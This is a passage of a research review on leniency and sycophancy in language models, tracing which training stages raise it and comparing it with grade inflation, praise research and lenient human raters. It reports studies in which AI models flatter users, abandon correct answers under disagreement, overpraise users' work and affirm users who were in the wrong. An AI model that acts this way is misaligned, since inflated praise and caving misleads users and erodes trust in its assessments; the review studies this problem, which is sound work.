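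*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) has the widest coverage, with 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of training. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then compared how the model responded when the user disagreed and when the user made a neutral remark. In most lines, the models already gave way to disagreement before post-training. OLMo 3 7B changed abruptly when its developers began mixing instruction-style text into the later part of pretraining. Before that, disagreement made it 24 points more likely to abandon the verdict. Within 2,000 training steps, disagreement made it 59 points more likely to do so. The median change from base version to final version was 11 points, counting increases and decreases alike.

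Preference training may have an effect that doesn't show up in the averages. Huang and Cai also recorded which questions each model gave in to pressure on, and tried to predict that pattern in the final model. For Tülu 3 8B, using its own preference-stage version as a predictor removed 85% of the error that remained after accounting for how the model behaves without pressure. Using another assistant trained from the same base model removed only 19%. If feedback works similarly, preference training could change which essays a model marks leniently without changing its average mark, and a study that compared only averages would miss this.

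### Different directions in different models

If approval made models lenient in general, we might expect post-training to shift them all the same way. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a shift in forecasts. They described situations such as someone taking an exam, and asked a model separately for the probability of success, *s*⁺, and the probability of failure, *s*⁻, both out of 100. Their measure is

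skew = *s*⁺ − (100 − *s*⁻)

A model that puts success at 60 and failure at 50 has a skew of +10, which the researchers interpret as optimism. They compared eleven base models with the chat versions their developers made from them. All five Qwen models became less optimistic, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and all four Llama models became more optimistic, by 15.2 to 40.9. The one Gemma model rose by 53.5 points. The one Mistral model fell by 2.8, but its base version gave a usable answer only about 11% of the time, so that result means little.

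A positive skew on this measure may reflect optimism or a tendency to give high probabilities to whatever the question mentions. The measure simplifies to *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ − 100, so a model that puts success at 50 and failure at 60 also scores +10, even though it gives failure the higher probability. Cho and Koshiyama separate the two terms for some models and find that GPT-5.4-mini rates both good and bad outcomes above 50 on average.

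Even a clean measure of optimism would be only indirect evidence about feedback, because feedback judges work that already exists, and its reader is usually the person who made that work. A model could give an optimistic forecast of our student's chances of passing and still be hard on her essay. When Cho and Koshiyama changed the person in the scenario from a stranger to "you" or "your friend", the scores of the two models they tested moved by less than two points. By contrast, the assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested commented more warmly when the user claimed to have written the text. Changing the task can also turn optimism into caution, as it did for six of the seven models in a pilot that asked how strongly they would recommend a course of action.

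Still, the split between Qwen and Llama is evidence that post-training doesn't have a single effect. Cho and Koshiyama suggest, but haven't tested, that Qwen's developers gave more weight to truthfulness in their reward and Llama's gave more to helpfulness. If they are right, the result is also compatible with the first answer, whose mechanism depends on what the reward favours.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the first answer. Consistency training further trains a model so that its answers agree with one another, often by having it imitate a selection of its own outputs. Africa and Mani first made models sycophantic on purpose by fine-tuning each one on about 20 examples in which a user proposes the right greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirms it. They tested the models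 on users who propose a wrong divisor, then applied five kinds of consistency training. On average, the share of wrong answers confirmed rose by 19.8 percentage points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 points in the instruct version.

They conclude that RLHF protects a model against this failure, nearly the reverse of what the first answer would suggest. But the instruct version had been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the comparison doesn't show which one protected it. The result may also reflect a ceiling, since the average rate of confirming wrong answers across all their models was already 78% before consistency training, and a model that began near 100% could hardly get worse. The result shows that post-training can make a model less prone to *later* increases in sycophancy, but it may still have made the model somewhat sycophantic in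 the first place.

### Preference optimisation and selection for approval

The obvious reply to the evidence on stages is that human approval enters training long before the preference stage. People wrote the fine-tuning examples to please a reader or an employer, or chose them from a larger set because they read well. *Don't Blame The Preferences* concedes that many of its examples came from models that had already been through preference training. Developers also use reward models to choose fine-tuning examples, and Africa and Mani note that the published recipes for Llama include this kind of best-of-N selection.

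In the idealised best-of-four example of the previous section, selection alone raised the share of lenient answers from 30% to 76%. If developers fine-tuned a new model to imitate the selected answers, it would be about that lenient before its own preference training began. Anyone who measured its leniency after each training stage would attribute the whole rise to supervised fine-tuning.

The claim that preference optimisation causes leniency is different from the claim that selection for approval does. Preference optimisation is a single training stage that raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. Selection for approval happens at any stage where someone keeps the text that people like and discards the rest. The jump at fine-tuning in OLMo 2 and the advice scores in *Don't Blame The Preferences* are evidence against preference optimisation as the main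 cause. They provide almost no evidence about selection for approval, because the researchers did not vary how the fine-tuning examples were chosen.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that preference optimisation can raise sycophancy when nobody has selected for approval. OLMo 3 7B dropped a correct answer under challenge 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% of the time after direct preference optimisation. For about half of the training pairs, the developers always labelled the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and the answer from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected. GPT-4.1 judged most of the others. The pairs did not favour false agreement, since an answer that endorsed a user's false premise was preferred only 10.6% of the time when the other answer did not endorse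 it.

The preferred answers came from a larger model than the rejected ones, and the larger model gives up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller. Training towards the larger model's answers and away from the smaller model's apparently transferred that habit along with the models' other differences. Blank and colleagues checked this by swapping the labels so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, and the trained model's rate of giving up correct answers fell to 0.6%. They also repeated the training with fifteen pairs of teacher models, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. Training only to imitate the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase in that rate.

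This is an alternative to the first answer. The pairs contained no visible reward for agreement, so a developer who inspected them for flattery would have found nothing wrong. It also gives a reason why recipes differ. Tülu 3's preference pairs came from a mixed pool of models with GPT-4-class judging, and its rate fell slightly at that stage. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt the pairs with the large and tiny Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. The account does not explain why Qwen3-32B gives way so often. Its developers may have selected for approval at some point, and the experiment does not rule that out.

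*Don't Blame The Preferences* tested the same stages of OLMo 3 as Blank and colleagues, but found a rise of only 3.3 points at preference optimisation, where they found 20. It used maths and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals, while Blank and colleagues used general-knowledge questions that every model could answer. The share of the problem attributed to preference training evidently depends on the test, so it would be unwise to apply any such figure to essay feedback.

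Africa and Mani's study also includes the opposite case, selection for approval without preference optimisation. They had their deliberately sycophantic models write several answers to each prompt, then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train the models on the answer that a separate reward model scored highest. Sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs, although only by 1.5 points on average. When the models were trained on a single answer of their own, with no selection, it fell by 0.7 points on average. The effect is small, and a reward model's score is only a stand-in for human approval, but the direction is the one the reply predicts.

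Gupta and colleagues' exception, the base version of Qwen 2.5, may also belong here. Its developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the base version already follows misleading cues, though they can't test it. If they are right, a model labeled "base" can still be influenced by other models' post-training.

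Selection for approval can explain almost any result, which weakens it as an explanation. Most published text pleased somebody, so no finding about training stages could count against the explanation unless its defenders specify who selected what, and for which quality. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports a preliminary check that scored a public collection of human preferences with the same internal measure. The collection activated the agreeing direction less than either the fine-tuning or the preference data did. This is mild evidence that people's preferences are not the main source, at least for agreement.

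### What happens with feedback on work

None of these stage-by-stage comparisons measured feedback on work that users had submitted. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured excessive praise of users' answers in four released models, and their results support the idea that leniency is local. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of its responses to users' moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% of those on economics questions and 0.3% of those on chemistry. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 overpraised in 53.9% of responses and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 67.7%. Most of the excess praise was for the answer itself rather than the user's intelligence or effort. An essay has no answer key, so it probably has more in common with moral reasoning than with chemistry. But the study tested finished models, so its results can't be used to identify which stage of training produced the praise.

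Feedback sycophancy rose during both of Sharma and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, which is still the closest thing to a comparison of training stages for feedback itself. This favours the first answer, but the evidence comes from two assistants from 2023 or earlier and doesn't measure leniency directly.

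## The case that generous marks and praise are earned or useful

The third answer is that much generous feedback needs no correction. Some of it is earned. If students write better essays than they used to, marks should rise. Other feedback is kinder than the work deserves but does the recipient good, for example by keeping a discouraged student writing. Someone who thinks leniency is useful can agree that models are lenient and still not want developers to change that.

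Whether leniency is useful depends on what the feedback is for. Feedback can motivate the recipient, guide her next attempt, or inform third parties such as universities and employers. Our student's teacher gave her 60 for an essay that deserved 50. The extra ten marks may encourage her to write another essay, but they don't help her fix the argument and may hide that it needs fixing. An admissions officer who trusts the 60 will overestimate her, perhaps to the disadvantage of an applicant with a stricter teacher.

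An admissions officer who knows that a teacher adds ten marks to everything can subtract them, but subtraction can't separate students whose marks are bunched together at the top of the scale. By Claybaugh's figures, two Harvard grades drawn at random would both have been As about 6% of the time in 2005 and about 36% of the time in 2025.

Giving many students high marks is a problem only if grades are supposed to rank people. A driving test certifies that someone can drive safely, and its examiners aren't lenient just because most candidates pass. A course grade could work the same way, certifying that a student has mastered the material. This defence requires a fixed standard, but if 60% of students meet one, then 60% should get the mark that certifies it.

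### Are higher marks earned?

In *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* (*American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, 2022), Denning, Eide and colleagues found that rising grades may explain why more American students now finish college. They compared national samples of the high-school classes of 1992 and 2004. Among those who went to college, the share who graduated within eight years of finishing high school rose from 48.7% to 52.5%. They then estimated what the later share would have been if first-year college grades had stayed at their earlier level. By this estimate, higher grades account for 3.57 points of the 3.77-point rise, or 95%. They don't treat the figure as causal, since grades also reflect other things, such as which college a student attends.

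Students may have earned some of the rise in college grades. At nine large public universities, first-year averages rose by 0.019 grade points a year in the 1990s. Among students with the same admission test scores, backgrounds, majors and first courses, the rise was 0.014 points a year, so stronger students and different choices of major and course may explain about a quarter of it. At a public liberal arts college, students with the same score on an identical science exam got better course grades in later years. Better teaching doesn't easily explain this, because it should have raised the exam scores too. But the exam counted for at most 26% of the grade, so students may have improved at coursework that it didn't test.

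If lower standards did help more people graduate, they had a benefit. The economist Zachary Bleemer told Inside Higher Ed that students who stay in college because of inflated grades could learn more overall, even if they learn less in each course. He also said the study isn't "smoking-gun evidence" that inflation raises graduation rates.

### What lenient teachers do for their students

In *Easy A's, Less Pay*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of leniency among high school teachers, giving higher marks across the board and passing students who would otherwise fail. They call the first "mean grade inflation", but it is leniency rather than inflation because their measure compares teachers with one another, not one year with another.

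They measured it as the amount by which a teacher's grades exceed what her students' test scores, earlier grades and other records predict. They measured how readily she passes students in a similar way. The records came from Los Angeles for 2004–2013 and Maryland for 2013–2023. To estimate the effects of each habit, they compared students with similar records, holding constant the other habit and the teacher's skill at improving test scores, attendance and behaviour. The table gives the effects of one year with maths and English teachers who are one standard deviation more lenient.

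| Outcome | Higher marks overall, Los Angeles | Higher marks overall, Maryland | Easier passing, Los Angeles | Easier passing, Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths score the next year | −0.024 standard deviations | Smaller reduction | No effect | No effect |
| Graduating from high school within five years | −0.8 points | −0.1 points | +0.5 points | +0.2 points |
| Taking the SAT, a college admission test | −0.5 points | −0.5 points | No effect | No effect |

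Easier passing also made students less likely to repeat a year, by 1.2 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.4 in Maryland. Weaker students benefited most, as one would expect, since strong students are in little danger of failing. In Maryland, however, easier passing reduced the share of students who completed four-year degrees.

Higher marks overall reduced earnings by about $56 to $145 a year over the first six years after high school. From this, Denning and colleagues calculate that a teacher who is one standard deviation more lenient costs her students a combined $213,872 in lifetime earnings for each year she teaches, or about $2,300 for each of her 92 students. The calculation assumes that the early percentage loss lasts for a whole career, which the data can't yet show.

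The study also tests whether the high marks were earned. A teacher who taught valuable skills that standardised tests miss, such as working in groups, would look lenient on this measure. Her students should then do better the next year, but students of high-marking teachers did worse. Schools didn't assign students to teachers at random, so some hidden difference between classes could still be responsible, though it would have to exist in both school systems, since their results were broadly similar.

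Strict marking also seems to help younger children. In *Do High Grading Standards Affect Student Performance?* (2000, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2004), Figlio and Lucas followed pupils in grades 3 to 5 in one Florida county as they moved between strict and easy teachers. They measured strictness by comparing teachers' grades with state test scores, and measured progress with a different test. A teacher one standard deviation stricter added about a fifth of a year's progress. Pupils who started well below average neither gained nor lost. In Education Next's *The Gentleman's A*, Figlio and Lucas describe a survey of parents with two children at these schools. The parents gave more homework help to the child with the stricter teacher, but were 50% more likely to give a strict teacher a B or below.

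The estimate of a fifth of a year is probably too high. In their 2026 paper, Denning and colleagues point out that pupils whose test scores are high for their grades may have a strict marker or a good teacher. When they applied the Florida measure to Los Angeles, its correlation with teachers' skill at raising test scores was 0.76. Their own estimate holds that skill constant and implies that a difference in leniency affects maths scores about a fifth as much as an equally large difference in skill.

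*The Impact of Grading Standards on Student Achievement* (Betts and Grogger, 2003, *Economics of Education Review*) found that high schools with stricter standards had higher test scores, especially among the strongest students, but that stricter standards lowered graduation rates among Black and Hispanic students. This fits the American college data, in which a higher grade average makes the most difference to graduation when the average is low. The case for lenient marking is therefore strongest at the pass mark and much weaker for turning a B into an A.

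Students may study less, and so learn less, when their teachers grade leniently. *Real Costs of Nominal Grade Inflation?* (Babcock, 2010, *Economic Inquiry*) used 12 quarters of course evaluations from the University of California, San Diego, to compare classes in which the same instructor taught the same course. Average study time was about 50% lower in classes where the average expected grade was an A than in those where it was a C. Studying more could also raise expected grades, but that would make the true effect look smaller.

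Denning and colleagues cite research in which students who received higher averages by chance benefited in the long run. Lenient teachers can still harm students, and the difference may lie in what the whole class expects. A student's study time depended more on the grades her classmates expected than on the grade she expected herself. A lucky mark improves her record without giving her reason to expect another, while a class that knows As come easily has less reason to work.

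Lenient marks can also mislead employers who know that the marks are lenient. In *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*, an IZA discussion paper, Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026) found that managers treated candidates with inflated As as an unusually able group, although everyone knew that the grades were inflated. Candidates with As gained a wage advantage at the expense of the managers and the other candidates. When grades distinguished less between candidates, managers relied more on their prior beliefs, and those whose beliefs favoured men widened the gender pay gap.

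### When praise helps

Praise has no direct effect on a student's record, so the case for generous praise depends mainly on motivation. Henderlong and Lepper (2002), in *The Effects of Praise on Children’s Intrinsic Motivation*, reviewed the research and found that praise can increase children's motivation, reduce it or leave it unchanged. If a child believes the praise is sincere, it helps most when it

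- credits something she can control, such as her strategy;
- leaves her feeling that she is working for her own reasons;
- makes her feel competent without relying on comparisons with other children; and
- sets a standard she can reach.

Undeserved praise can easily fail to meet these conditions. A student who suspects her essay is weak may find praise for it insincere. Praise for a very easy task can lead people to conclude that they have little ability. Henderlong and Lepper also cite studies of expert tutors in which the least effective praised most effusively, though this correlation doesn't show that the praise made them less effective.

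In *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited*, Corpus and Good (2020) found that these conditions were still a good way to organise the evidence two decades later. They describe a 2014 study of inflated praise by Brummelman and colleagues, in which children were told, for example, that a drawing was "incredibly beautiful". Children with low self-esteem tended to avoid challenges after hearing such praise, presumably because it implied a standard they doubted they could meet. Adults also seem to give these children more inflated praise, so the children it discourages may hear it most.

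Understating a child's achievements isn't safe either. In a study by Lee and colleagues that Corpus and Good cite, children who believed their parents' praise overstated or understated their performance had lower achievement and more depression. Corpus and Good also report an experiment in primary-school maths lessons, where specific praise was better than general praise at keeping pupils working. Pupils also learn from specific praise what they did well and should do again.

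Most of this research studied children praised by adults. Users may discount a chatbot's praise because they think it praises everyone, or trust it more because they think a machine has no reason to flatter them.

### Models that affirm their users

Many people who turn to a chatbot want support more than an assessment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, cites a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having serious conversations with AI instead of people. The paper offers the most direct evidence of how affirmation affects adult users, but it covers personal conflicts and conduct and did not test feedback on work.

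Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human judgements and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 points higher. For the other comparison, the researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time, which cannot be expressed as a percentage increase from zero. Because of how the posts were chosen, this comparison shows how models handle clear wrongdoing rather than typical disputes.

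The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns. Across the experiments, people who received affirming replies rated themselves 25–62% more in the right and were 10–28% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The smallest effects came from the live conversations, where willingness to make amends fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

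Participants nevertheless preferred the affirming replies, rating them higher in quality and saying they were more likely to use the model again. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* also reports that participants found the affirming and critical models equally objective. Like the Florida parents who gave strict teachers lower ratings, they favoured lenient feedback without seeming to notice its drawbacks.

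The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live conversations, nobody established who was at fault, and some participants may have owed no apology. The imagined dilemmas, which had an independent verdict, therefore better support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that affirmation distorts judgement.

A student who is told that her weak essay is clear may see less reason to revise it, much as the participants saw less reason to apologise. But someone else usually marks the essay later, and she can then learn that it is weak, whereas a person who decides not to apologise may never hear the other person's side.

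### A kind tone and an accurate verdict

A rater can make feedback more encouraging without inflating the rating. The student's chatbot could tell her, "This would probably get about 50. The opening is clear, but the second paragraph needs evidence, and adding some would help a lot." That feedback is encouraging and specific, and it doesn't overstate the essay's quality.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone and verdict separately. The 804 participants read affirming or critical replies in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, so most of the harm seems to have come from the verdict. But warmth also didn't significantly raise the replies' quality ratings or participants' willingness to return. A friendlier style may not be enough to make candid feedback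 as popular as affirmation, although this experiment tested informality and emotion rather than tactful criticism.

Tact can also make a verdict harder to notice. Cheng and colleagues tried replies that neither endorsed nor condemned the user's behaviour, and people often took them as approval. A student who reads only that her essay has "a clear argument" and "room to develop" could make the same mistake, so kind feedback on weak work still has to say plainly that the work is weak.

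## Whether pressure from the person judged makes human raters lenient

Teachers and managers are a useful comparison for language models only if pressure from the people they rate makes them lenient. They could also be lenient for other reasons. For example, a teacher may want to encourage a struggling student who has no power over her, or she may not know what an essay worth 50 looks like. Some kinds of pressure also have no equivalent in model training, so it matters which kinds the evidence links to leniency.

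### Fear of conflict and managers' own interests

The student's manager has to deliver her appraisal face to face and then work with her the next day. A generous rating avoids an awkward conversation, and it can serve other purposes too. In 1987 Longenecker, Sims and Gioia published interviews in which executives said they adjusted appraisals on purpose. According to the summary in *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998), managers sometimes raised ratings to reward subordinates they liked, encourage loyalty or promote their own agendas, but they sometimes lowered them to punish a rebellious subordinate who had worked well. Wang, Wong and Kwong likewise found that raters inflate some people's ratings and deflate others' depending on the raters' goals (described in HKUST, 2010). This is good evidence that managers manipulate ratings, though not always to be lenient.

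Interviews also can't show how much these motives matter on average. Jawahar and Williams combined 22 experiments, with a total sample of 57,775, in which some raters believed their ratings would affect pay, promotion or retention and others rated for research or staff development. The first group's ratings were 0.25 standard deviations higher, or 0.32 after correcting for the ratings' unreliability. A difference of 0.32 would move an employee from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Three studies supplied 92% of the sample, so Jawahar and Williams weighted every study equally. Weighting by sample size would have raised the uncorrected difference to 0.40.

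The effect depended heavily on the setting.

| What varied between studies | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Field, 0.41 | Laboratory, 0.09 |
| Who rated | People in organisations, 0.50 | Students, 0.22 |
| Direction | Superiors rating subordinates, 0.40 | Subordinates rating superiors, 0.09 |
| What the rater saw | Live behaviour, 0.41 | Written description, 0.15; video, −0.04 |

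Pressure from the person judged would produce this pattern, because a manager has to deal with the consequences of rating a real subordinate, unlike a student rating a stranger from a written description. The four rows aren't independent, though, because laboratory studies tend to use students and written descriptions. There were also only six laboratory studies and two with video.

The effects differed widely between studies, even after allowing for chance. Jawahar and Williams estimate that 95% of true effects lie between −0.46 and 1.11. If the true effects are normally distributed, consequences make ratings harsher in about one setting in five, which fits the executives' accounts of using ratings to punish people.

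We also can't tell the motive from these experiments. When pay depends on a rating, the manager has more reason to feel sorry for the employee and to expect a quarrel, and perhaps has more at stake personally. McNeal cites a narrower study, by Yun and colleagues, in which raters were more lenient when they knew they would have to give the feedback face to face, which suggests they wanted to avoid confrontation. But McNeal also cites Tziner and colleagues, who found that raters who thought their ratings would affect important decisions were less lenient than those who thought the appraisal inconsequential. Perhaps people take more care when they trust the appraisal system, in which case consequences can encourage accuracy as well as leniency.

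Another objection is that leniency depends more on the rater than on the situation. McNeal reports that in samples of police sergeants, patrol officers and nurses, differences in raters' leniency accounted for over a quarter of the variation in ratings. This shows that some people habitually rate more leniently than others, but it doesn't rule out pressure. If every rater at a firm added five points to avoid arguments, the differences between raters would stay the same.

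### Uncertainty with lopsided costs

A manager can rate too highly even when she is trying to be accurate. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, show that this happens if she is unsure how good an employee is and minds giving an unfairly low rating more than an unfairly high one.

Suppose employees' true competence *x* follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation θ. The manager sees a performance *y*, which equals *x* plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and then chooses a rating *z*. A rating that is too low costs her λ(*x* − *z*), and one that is too high costs her *z* − *x*, with λ above 1. (These symbols have different meanings from those in the Rasch model.)

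An unusually good performance is probably partly luck, so she should adjust her estimate towards the mean. Her best estimate is *m* + *k*(*y* − *m*), where *k* = θ²/(θ² + σ²). Her remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of *s* = σθ/√(σ² + θ²).

Now consider raising the rating by one small step. The step costs 1 if the rating is already too high and saves λ if it is still too low. She should keep going until the two balance:

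P(*x* < *z*) = λ × P(*x* > *z*), so P(*x* < *z*) = λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 6, she stops when she thinks there is a six-in-seven chance that the rating is too generous. For a normal distribution this gives

*z* = *m* + *k*(*y* − *m*) + *s* × Φ⁻¹(λ/(1 + λ))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations above the mean. The last term is her leniency.

Golman and Bhatia's example has *m* = 50, θ = 8, σ = 6 and λ = 6, which gives *k* = 0.64 and *s* = 4.8. A probability of 6/7 corresponds to 1.07 standard deviations, so the rater adds 4.8 × 1.07 = 5.1 marks to every estimate. An employee whose performance looks like a 40 has a best estimate of 43.6 and receives 48.7. One whose performance looks like a 60 has a best estimate of 56.4 and receives 61.5, which is higher than the performance she saw.

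The table shows how many marks she adds if the noise and the cost ratio change but everything else stays the same.

| Noise (σ) | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 0 | 2.9 | 7.1 |

A manager is lenient only if she is uncertain about an employee's competence and minds rating too low more than rating too high. If she sees competence perfectly, she has no reason to hedge, and if she minds both errors equally (λ = 1), she gives her best estimate. Uncertainty alone is enough to compress ratings, because even a manager with λ = 1 discounts unusual performances. When leniency and compression combine, weak employees gain most. With σ = 6 and λ = 6, an employee whose true competence is 40 gets 48.7 on average, while one at 70 gets 67.9.

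The cost ratio λ can come from sympathy, from not wanting to discourage people or from fear of a quarrel, so the model covers the motives of the previous section as well as gentler ones. Golman and Bhatia work out the case of sympathy about pay, where

λ = (1 + ηβ)/(1 − ηβ)

Here η is how much the manager cares about the employee's welfare relative to accuracy, and β is how strongly pay depends on the rating. If pay doesn't depend on the rating, β is 0, λ is 1 and the leniency disappears. This matches the direction of Jawahar and Williams's result, although their experiments compared ratings only with one another, so they can't show whether the research ratings were accurate.

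The model is weak because λ can't be observed directly and some value of it will fit almost any average amount of leniency. The link with uncertainty is easier to test. Golman and Bhatia cite a field study by Bol (2011), in which ratings were more biased where information was hard to gather and managers had strong relationships with employees. But vague evidence also makes it easier to get away with a deliberately inflated rating, so managers who don't care about accuracy might show the same pattern. At least some of the executives Longenecker and colleagues interviewed seem not to have cared about accuracy.

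### Being rated in return

Students who get better grades tend to rate their teachers more highly. Stroebe (2016), in *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching*, reports that grades account for about 10% of the variation in ratings. In one review he cites, the correlation is .21 between students in the same class and .31 between classes. These associations are modest. If grades and ratings are normally distributed, a correlation of .21 means that, of two students picked at random from a class, the one with the better grade gives the higher rating about 57% of the time.

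The rival explanation is that students who learn more get higher grades and also give their teachers higher ratings. Good teaching would then raise both, and the ratings would be a valid measure of it. Stroebe argues that this can't explain the correlation within a class, where everyone has the same teacher. That is slightly too strong, because one student may learn much more from the same lectures than another and praise them sincerely.

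Studies that hold learning constant are more informative. Krautmann and Sander (1999), in *Grades and student evaluations of teachers*, found that among teachers whose students had learned equally much, those who gave higher grades still got better evaluations. Weinberg, Fleisher and Hashimoto (2007) measured learning by students' grades in later courses. They found that evaluations rose with current grades but were unrelated to learning after controlling for current grades. They offer evidence that this is partly because students don't know how much they have learned.

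Stroebe cites five studies, including Carrell and West's (2010), in which students' ratings of their teachers were positively related to performance in the course itself but unrelated or negatively related to performance in courses that built on it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ratings reward good teaching, but it doesn't prove that lenient marking is responsible. A teacher who drills students for the exam could get high grades and good ratings, followed by poor results in later courses, without marking leniently. A college that lowers grades by rule, as Wellesley did, offers a cleaner test of whether marking affects ratings.

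For ratings to cause leniency, teachers must also respond to them. Stroebe describes two ways this could happen. Some teachers believe that students prefer easy courses and deliberately lower their standards. Others lower them unintentionally, through trial and error. After complaints, a teacher might spend more time on the difficult topics and cover fewer topics overall. If her ratings improve, she keeps the change, which also makes the course easier and raises grades.

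The history of American grading only partly supports this account. According to figures Stroebe cites, the share of colleges that collected student evaluations rose from 29% in 1973 to 68% in 1983 and 86% in 1993. Average grades rose from the 1980s onwards, which fits the account, but they had also risen steeply in the 1960s and levelled off in the 1970s, just as evaluations were spreading. Student ratings can't have caused the earlier rise, so other things must have mattered too. At Harvard, as we have seen, grades only weakly predict a course's ratings.

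On balance, it is likely that easier grading buys somewhat better ratings. The evidence that this has made teachers much more lenient is weaker.

### Public ratings

Online customers rarely have to face the person they rate, but their ratings rise too. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' ratings of sellers became substantially more positive over time in five online marketplaces. For one marketplace with detailed records, the paper's earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributes at least 35–45% of the increase to raters applying lower standards, which is inflation in the strict sense. Greater satisfaction among buyers might explain some of the rest.

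Their explanation assumes that giving bad feedback has a downside for the rater, and that what counts as bad feedback depends on what future customers infer from it. Imagine a site where a typical freelancer gets four stars out of five. A mildly disappointed client should give three, but three would hurt the freelancer, so the client gives four. If enough clients do this, customers learn that four stars can mean disappointing work. Now a reasonably happy client, who would once have given four, has to give five to avoid hurting the freelancer. Eventually almost everyone has five stars, even if clients are no more generous than they were at the start, and the scale can no longer distinguish excellent work from adequate work.

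Clients rated freelancers candidly while feedback was private, but ratings began to inflate once it suddenly became public. Because the same site collected feedback throughout, this comes closer to isolating the effect of pressure than anything in the research on teachers. However, it is only one change on one site, and it doesn't show whether clients feared a reaction from the freelancer or were reluctant to damage someone's livelihood.

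Pressure probably isn't the only cause of leniency even here. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) describes a randomised trial on a large online labour market that gave clients a rating scale of mostly positive phrases, so that they could distinguish degrees of good work. This curbed inflation and made the ratings substantially more informative, so some of the leniency must have come from the form. But the new phrases may also have relieved pressure, because a client who can describe middling work in kind words has less to feel bad about.

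### What carries over to language models

Some of these mechanisms have close counterparts in preference training, and others have none. Whose approval the training uses also matters, because users who click thumbs-up are rating feedback they received, while paid workers usually are not.

| Cause of leniency in people | Training on paid workers' choices | Training on users' ratings of their own feedback |
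|---|---|---|
| Fear of conflict | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Manager's own interests | No counterpart in the model | Only through the company, which wants users to return |
| Uncertainty with lopsided costs | Possible | Likely |
| Being rated in return | Partial | Close |
| Public ratings that redefine a bad score | No counterpart | No direct counterpart |

A language model has no career to protect and won't meet the student whose essay it comments on. The paid worker who compares two comments on the essay won't meet her either. Of the human raters above, this worker is most like the laboratory raters in Jawahar and Williams's analysis, who judged strangers without consequences. The purpose of the rating had almost no effect on them. If fear and self-interest were the only causes of human leniency, training on paid workers' choices should produce little of it. That would favour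 the second answer. A model could still pick up some leniency indirectly, by imitating comments that teachers and managers wrote under pressure.

Golman and Bhatia's mechanism requires only uncertainty and a reward that penalises harshness more than overpraise, so it can work without fear or career concerns. Such a reward could arise even if raters dislike both errors equally. Suppose they notice every unfair criticism but only one unfair compliment in six. On average, a mark that is too low is penalised six times as heavily as one that is equally far too high, so λ is 6. A model trained to maximise approval would do best by adding about five marks if it were as uncertain about an essay as the manager was about her employee. The student is likely to notice unfair criticism of her own essay but much less likely to notice unfair praise, since she probably thinks the essay is good. A paid worker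 who has skimmed it may miss both, which would make the penalties less unequal.

Naveed and Fain's participants penalised candour more than they rewarded extra flattery, but they were discussing policy, and the ratio for essays could be quite different. If uncertainty about quality makes models lenient, they should be most lenient where quality is hardest to judge. Vennemeyer and colleagues did find far more excessive praise for moral reasoning than for chemistry, although people may also care more about approval of their moral views. If uncertainty is the main cause, leniency should shrink as models get better at judging essays, but better judgement alone won't reduce it if raters just like pleasant comments.

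Of the pressures on human raters, being rated in return is the most similar to preference training, especially when the rater adapts by trial and error. In Stroebe's account, a teacher keeps whatever changes her students reward, without intending to be lenient. Preference training shapes a model's answers in much the same way. The preferences are also similar in size. Of two students, the one with the better grade gives the higher rating about 57% of the time, and the strongest single feature in Sharma and colleagues' data raised an answer's chance of being preferred to about 56%. The 57% figure reflects a correlation, so the effect of a better grade on ratings may be smaller.

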